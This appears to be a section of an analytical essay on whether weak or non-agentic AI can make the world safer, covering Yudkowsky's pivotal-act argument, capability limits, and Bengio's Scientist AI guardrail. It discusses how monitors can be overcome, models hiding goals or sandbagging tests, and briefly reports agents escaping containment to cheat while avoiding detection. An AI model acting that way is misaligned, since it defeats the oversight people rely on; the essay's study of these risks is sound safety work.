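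Some powerful systems still have little direct influence on the world. A program that only generates pictures doesn't directly control anything, and a model can predict protein shapes on a computer that does nothing else. But this is no longer true of the most capable general models.

### The deactivated bomb

Chin compared a dormant AI to a deactivated nuclear bomb. An accident suggests that the method of deactivation matters a great deal. On 24 January 1961, an American B-52 bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up in the air near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and both bombs fell. The break-up pulled on one bomb's release mechanism much as a deliberate drop would have. That bomb's parachute opened, and the bomb went through most of the steps that arm it.

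In 1969, Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia National Laboratories, reviewed the accident. In a memo that the Guardian published in 2013, he concluded that three of the bomb's four safeguards had failed to protect it, and that one simple low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. Searchers found the corresponding switch on the second bomb in the "armed" position. That bomb did not explode either, because a different switch had stayed open.

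Four safeguards gave much less protection than their number suggested, because the aircraft's break-up defeated several of them at once. The break-up was especially dangerous because the bomb had no mechanism for telling it apart from an order to drop.

The Goldsboro bombs were working weapons held back by switches, not deactivated ones. A bomb with its nuclear material removed could not have produced a nuclear explosion, whatever happened to its wiring. An AI that lacks the knowledge or skill to do serious harm is like that bomb. Most systems that people might call dormant are probably more like the Goldsboro bombs, able to do serious harm once they get a cue, a tool or a permission.

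The comparison with a bomb understates the risk from AI in one respect. Nobody profits from arming a bomb in peacetime, and armed forces spend a lot of money to prevent it, but companies earn money by connecting their models to more things.

From the 1970s, American nuclear bombs increasingly included "weak links", parts that are essential for a nuclear explosion and are designed to fail early in a fire or crash, so that an accident tends to leave the bomb unable to explode. An AI developer can do something similar by making an agent's access to accounts expire unless a person renews it, or by having its tools stop working whenever monitoring does. The agent would then lose its direct influence by default, although this would not help against a model whose parameters somebody else already holds.

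## Whether building harmless systems makes the world safer

Building a system that is certain never to do serious harm does not make people safe from a stronger system that somebody else builds. This objection would hold even if Chin's three-factor claim were entirely right, because the claim is about individual systems.

### Yudkowsky's argument about weak systems

Yudkowsky's remark about the kitchen sponge belongs to a longer argument in *AGI Ruin*, which runs roughly as follows:

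1. A weak system can be passively safe.
2. Building a weak system doesn't stop anyone else from building a dangerous one.
3. If the leading developers all held back, others would eventually catch up, because suitable chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving.
4. Somebody therefore has to use AI for a *pivotal act*, a single very large action that prevents other people from building an AI that destroys the world.
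5. Any AI that could perform such an act is too powerful to be passively safe.

Yudkowsky concludes that researchers have to align a powerful system, no matter how many harmless ones they can build. His example of a pivotal act is burning all GPUs, the chips developers use to train AI. He doesn't recommend this, and chose it because it takes slightly more power than he thinks a pivotal act requires.

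The first step is nearly true by definition, although Knight Capital's trading software shows that a very simple system isn't always a weak one. The second is true of just building a weak system, but a weak system that people use could still reduce the demand for dangerous ones. If Drexler is right that people mostly want particular services, a company that can buy a good, narrow service has less reason to pay for a general agent. Having that option wouldn't affect a developer who wants the general agent for its own sake.

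The third step depends on how fast others catch up. Yudkowsky guesses that two years after the first actor is able to destroy the world, five more will be. He accepts that restraint could last if hardware and software progress stopped completely everywhere. His claim is therefore that partial restraint only delays the danger. The delay could still be valuable, because if alignment takes ten years to solve, a twelve-year agreement is long enough.

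### Whether a weak act could be enough

The argument depends mostly on the fifth step. Yudkowsky's evidence is partly that people have looked for a "pivotal weak act" and found none. He also argues that if people already knew how to stop every dangerous project, they could do so today without AI. Since they can't, they need a system that can do things they could not work out for themselves, and he thinks such a system can't be safe merely because it is weak.

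But a system can have a superhuman skill without being dangerous in general. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins that chemists could not work out by hand, and Matteucci and colleagues gave it their lowest rating for dangerous characteristics. So a task that needs superhuman help doesn't always need a dangerous system. Predicting protein shapes doesn't stop other developers, though, so somebody would still have to find a narrow skill that does.

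Yudkowsky and Soares discuss two candidates for a harmless AI that would make the world safer in *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One is an AI that only talks, and persuades politicians around the world to ban dangerous AI. They reply that if good arguments are enough, people should present them now. If not, the AI would have to predict how people might react to many different messages and steer those people towards an unlikely outcome. This would take general abilities that the AI could also use for other things, just as an AI that learns to drive red cars can drive blue ones.

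The persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues complicate this reply. Their AI systems out-persuaded elite debaters, so slightly superhuman persuasion already exists in systems that haven't caused a catastrophe. However, such a small advantage wouldn't be enough to persuade every government to ban anything, and opponents of a ban could use the same models. Some levels of persuasive ability are evidently above human but not dangerous, but nobody has found anything decisive in that range.

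The other candidate is an AI that only writes mathematical proofs, which a simple program then checks. Yudkowsky and Soares ask which statement, once proved, would prevent the next AI from "acquiring a biolab and ruining the future". They complain that people picture the AI as narrow when asked whether it is safe, but as almost unlimited when asked how it would save the world.

Proofs could still help in smaller ways. Programmers can state mathematically that a program never lets one user read another's files, and proving this would close one route a hostile AI could use. Proofs about the software in monitoring devices could make it harder to cheat on an international agreement. Neither is a pivotal act, but protection might come from many small improvements together with governments that enforce the rules, rather than from one enormous action, as Yudkowsky's fourth step assumes.

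Yudkowsky and Soares partly accept this. They say that a worldwide regime allowing only proof-writing AI "could perhaps work", but that the safety would come from the regime, not the AI. I think they are right, so a lot depends on whether people can agree not to build dangerous systems.

### Sponge coordination and the case for regulation

Leake's "sponge coordination" is an agreement of this kind. Its advantage over a complete ban is that companies could still sell weak systems. Leake thought some companies might take the danger seriously enough to give up part, but not all, of their expected profits.

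But many developers would have to join, possibly including small teams, and Leake expected their number to grow as the resources needed to destroy the world kept falling. Suppose each developer that could build a dangerous system has a 99% chance of keeping the agreement in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that they all keep it for the year is about 90% with ten developers and about 0.004% with 1,000. Leake therefore saw sponge coordination as a temporary measure at best, until somebody built a fully aligned AI.

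A commenter agreed that it wouldn't work, but for a different reason. They argued that the present situation is unstable because people are themselves rapidly becoming unbounded optimisers. Making it stable would therefore take a deeper change than asking everyone to carry on much as before without building very powerful AI.

Supporters of regulation can accept that voluntary restraint is unstable, because laws exist partly to change what people gain by breaking an agreement. Suppose a company expects to make $10 billion from a forbidden system, and inspectors would catch it half the time. A penalty of more than $20 billion would make building the system unprofitable on average. A law also protects companies that would like to stop but fear losing customers to a rival. The law would be less effective against a company that expected its AI to put it beyond the reach of any court.

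Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, has called for guardrails similar to nuclear arms controls, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026). Inspectors would struggle to track finished models the way they count missiles and visit uranium plants, because a model is a file that anyone can copy. They would probably do better to monitor training, which for the largest models takes large numbers of specialised chips. This would stop working if someone could train a dangerous model on so few chips that inspectors missed them.

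Harmless systems could make such a law easier to pass. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out most chemicals that damage the ozone layer, succeeded partly because manufacturers could sell substitutes. Weak AI could be a similar substitute, but a less complete one. A fridge with a safer coolant still keeps food cold, while a weak AI can't do everything a strong one can.

### Limits on capability

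On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits would change over time, so AI would not be kept permanently weak, but a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

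Such an agreement needs a way to measure capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. If p is the probability that the model gave to each fragment that actually came next, then:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

A model that always gives the correct fragment a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely fragments. Better predictors have lower perplexity, so the agreement would set a minimum perplexity.

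Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. For example, suppose a model gives the correct fragment a 90% probability, and its developer adds a step that lowers this to 50% and spreads the rest over the other fragments. Perplexity rises from about 1.1 to 2, even though the model still ranks that fragment first.

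Kaplan also warned that the measure would lead developers to use more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at completing tasks without making it better at predicting text. A limit on perplexity alone could therefore restrict prediction while encouraging developers to build stronger agents.

A limit on the computing power used in training could miss capable models. Kaplan reported that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the state of the art, so a limit at that level would not have affected them. Time horizons like METR's are closer to what people fear, but a developer could make its model do badly on the test, or the model might do badly on purpose. Several measures together would be harder to game than any one of them. But even a perfect measure would restrict only the developers who had joined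 the agreement or whose governments enforced it.

### Scientist AI

A system could also be safe because it has no goals. Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI, the main attempt to build a useful system of this kind, is supposed to understand the world extremely well. Yudkowsky's fifth step concerns systems that are safe because they are weak, so it doesn't directly rule this out.

In the 2025 design, Bengio and colleagues separate knowing how the world works from answering questions about it. A *world model* proposes theories that could explain the data and gives each one a weight:

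weight of a theory ∝ 2^(−length in bits) × probability of the data if the theory is true

The first factor gives simpler theories more weight. If two theories explain the data equally well and one takes 10 more bits to write down, the longer one gets 1/1,024 of the other's weight. Bengio and colleagues think this will also reduce the weight of theories that contain a hidden agenda, because describing the agenda takes extra bits.

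An *inference machine* then answers questions by averaging the theories' predictions according to their weights. If two equally weighted theories give a new drug a 1% and a 40% chance of serious side effects, the machine should answer 20.5%. Ordinary training might settle on the first theory and report 1%, because that theory fits the data as well as the other. Exact averaging over every possible theory would take far too much computation, so a neural network has to approximate it. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the methods they would build on have worked only for short theories in particular fields.

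The Scientist AI also has to learn from human writing without imitating it. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) gives the example of a job applicant who says "I agree with you", perhaps only to get the job. The training data would record only that the applicant *said* this, which is true whether or not the applicant agrees. The system would then estimate whether the applicant does. A chatbot learns to produce such sentences, whereas the Scientist AI is supposed to explain them, as a psychologist would. The Scientist AI also keeps no memory between questions, so it has nowhere to store a plan.

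A harmless system could still help with research by proposing experiments likely to settle which theory is right, and people would carry them out.

### Using a predictor to guard an agent

Bengio and colleagues also want to use the Scientist AI as a *guardrail* on agents that other people build. It would estimate the chance that a proposed action causes harm, and ordinary code would block the action if that chance was too high. If the safety instructions were ambiguous, the Scientist AI would consider every plausible reading of them. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes installing a software patch. Before the agent installs it, the predictor estimates the benefits, the harms and how uncertain both are.

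A guardrail needs to predict the effects of actions, but it doesn't need goals of its own. In his talk, Bengio compared the agent to a prisoner, who may be deceptive, and the guardrail to a guard, who holds the keys and must not be deceptive. He also warned that powerful agents will eventually overcome weak monitors. The 2025 paper therefore requires a guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it guards, which rules out systems that are harmless only because they can do very little.

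The predictor can also check whether its own answers would cause harm before giving them. LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio launched in 2025 to develop the design, gives an example in *The Case for Scientist AI*. A user asks whether certain steps would produce five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, then a 30% chance that telling the user this would lead to harm, so it withholds the prediction.

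In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues give the exact rule. The *log-odds* of an event with probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). The system withholds an answer if:

log-odds of harm if it answers − log-odds of harm if it doesn't ≥ α

Here α is a threshold that the designers choose. If the chance of harm in the toxin example would be 1% without the answer, the difference is about 3.7. The rule is strict about rare disasters but lenient where harm is already likely. An increase from one in a million to one in 10,000 counts as 4.6, while an increase from 50% to 60% counts as only 0.4, although it adds far more harm. With α set at 1, the system would release an answer that caused this second increase.

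Many acceptable answers could also add up to an unacceptable risk, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. If 200 answers each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.05 and the effects added up, the chance of harm could rise from one in a million to about 2%. The designers would therefore need to limit the total as well. The rule also assumes that withholding an answer is safe, which is not true of a program steering a car round a bend.

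### What the 2026 safety argument establishes

LawZero presents *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) as a formal safety case. Its central argument is that a major harm would require the predictor to underestimate danger many times in a coordinated way. Training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers, so nothing selects for such coordination, and it could arise only by accident.

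Bengio and colleagues use the example of a predictor that guards a mental-health chatbot to illustrate how rare the accident might be. To let the chatbot seriously harm 100 healthy users, the predictor might have to misjudge 100 messages to each of them. If each error independently had a 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

They say this figure is only illustrative and that their theorem doesn't assume independence. But without independence, the chance of a dangerous predictor could be enormously higher. A predictor that had wrongly learned that friendly conversations are never harmful would make all 10,000 errors because of that one fault. If one predictor in 1,000 learned this, the chance would be about one in 1,000. The theorem limits the danger only if faults that cause many errors at once are rare.

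Bengio and colleagues suggest testing whether dangerous predictors are rare by training many predictors from different random starting points and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar training error. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, but finding none wouldn't prove it. The paper also specifies what the step separating facts from claims must achieve, but gives no finished algorithm for it. The result is best seen as a statement of what must be true for the design to be safe.

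LawZero says in its announcement that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety", because the honesty that makes predictions accurate also makes deception unlikely. Even if this is right, there can still be a trade-off between safety and usefulness. If a guardrail wrongly blocked 1% of harmless actions, independently of one another, an agent that needs 200 actions for a task would finish without interruption only 13% of the time. Its owner would be tempted to raise the threshold for blocking or remove the guardrail.

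### Objections to the design

One commenter on a forum post in which Bengio and colleagues summarised the 2025 paper thought it drew too sharp a line between agents and other systems. The commenter's example was a program that rates chess moves, which is a classifier but becomes a player once somebody treats its top-rated move as its choice. The commenter also argued that several world models might fit the data equally well and answer every question consistently, so a superintelligent system could choose among them for its own purposes without anyone being able to tell.

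Another commenter replied that agency is a matter of degree and depends largely on training. A system that takes actions for years and learns from a company's share price is almost certain to become a powerful agent. A system that learns only from the accuracy of each answer is much less likely to, because its training doesn't select it for causing particular outcomes. I think this is a good reason to prefer the Scientist AI to an ordinary agent, but it is far from a guarantee.

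A third commenter pointed out that the advantage could also shrink if a predictor needs more computing power than an agent to reach the same ability. If extra computing power makes hidden agency more likely, the total risk might be no lower. Bengio and colleagues expect the opposite, since more computation should bring their predictor closer to the single correct answer. Only experiments on predictors and agents of equal ability could settle this.

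A hidden goal would be especially hard to find if the model could tell when it was being trained, because it could behave well only during training. LawZero lists a study of whether language models can detect two kinds of noise in their own internal activity. Developers have often used one of them, dropout, during training, so the researchers discuss whether it could give models a signal of "training awareness". Developers can avoid using dropout, but there may be other signals that nobody has thought of.

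Bengio and colleagues accept that users could also turn the Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do next and carrying out the answers. They propose having a second copy check the answers, but this works only if the user can't remove that copy. They say that technical measures alone can't solve the problem, and also call for laws and treaties.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) raises a different difficulty with guardrails, arguing mathematically that a filter can't reliably block every harmful prompt to a more powerful AI. But if the guardrail is as capable as the agent, it is unclear why anyone would use the untrusted agent at all. One possible reason is that the agent already exists and belongs to someone who wants it to act. Running two equally capable systems could, however, cost roughly twice as much as running one,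 which would give an advantage to companies that leave out the guardrail. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) predicts that economic pressure will favour fully autonomous agents even though safer designs are possible.

### Protection from agents that nobody guards

A guardrail protects people only from the agents it is attached to. Suppose all agents are equally dangerous, 95% of them have a guardrail, and it blocks 99% of catastrophic actions. Then about 6% of the original danger remains. A perfect guardrail would reduce this only to 5%, whereas extending the original guardrail to 99% of agents would reduce it to about 2%. The real figures would probably be worse, because the most careless or hostile owners are the least likely to install a guardrail.

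Bengio and colleagues concede much of Yudkowsky's point. They write that a safe superintelligent *agent* may be necessary to defend humanity against a rogue one, since treaties can reduce the danger but not eliminate it. They would use their predictor, the Scientist AI, to investigate whether such an agent is possible. This is a better plan than asking an untrusted agent to design its own successor, but it means the predictor might not be enough by itself.

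LawZero has a more modest near-term aim of building a tool that can be attached to existing models, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026) described the Scientist AI in November as still being built, so there is no finished system to test yet.

Once such a guardrail exists, researchers could test it by having capable agents try to get harmful actions past it. They would compare it with an ordinary language model doing the same job, with both set to block the same share of harmless actions. They could also replay real incidents. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes cases from 2026, including agents that escaped containment to cheat on tasks while trying to avoid detection. A guardrail that missed these incidents would be of little use, but catching them would be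 weaker evidence that it works, since the predictor's training data might have included reports of them.

Good results would show that a non-agentic system can make a *guarded* agent safer. To answer Yudkowsky, researchers would also have to test the system against agents whose owners refuse a guardrail. For instance, one team could attack a simulated hospital network with an unrestricted agent. A second team would defend the network using only the predictor and ordinary security software, and a third would defend an identical network with its own agents. If the second team did as well as the third, even against stronger attackers, that would be good evidence that people can defend themselves without building dangerous agents.

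The second team's main disadvantage would probably be speed. An agent can try thousands of attacks while a person reads one prediction. The team could write code that acts on the predictions automatically, for example by disconnecting any computer likely to be under attack. But the more kinds of action the code can choose from, the more the whole defence becomes an agent, and its designers would then have to show that this agent is safe too.
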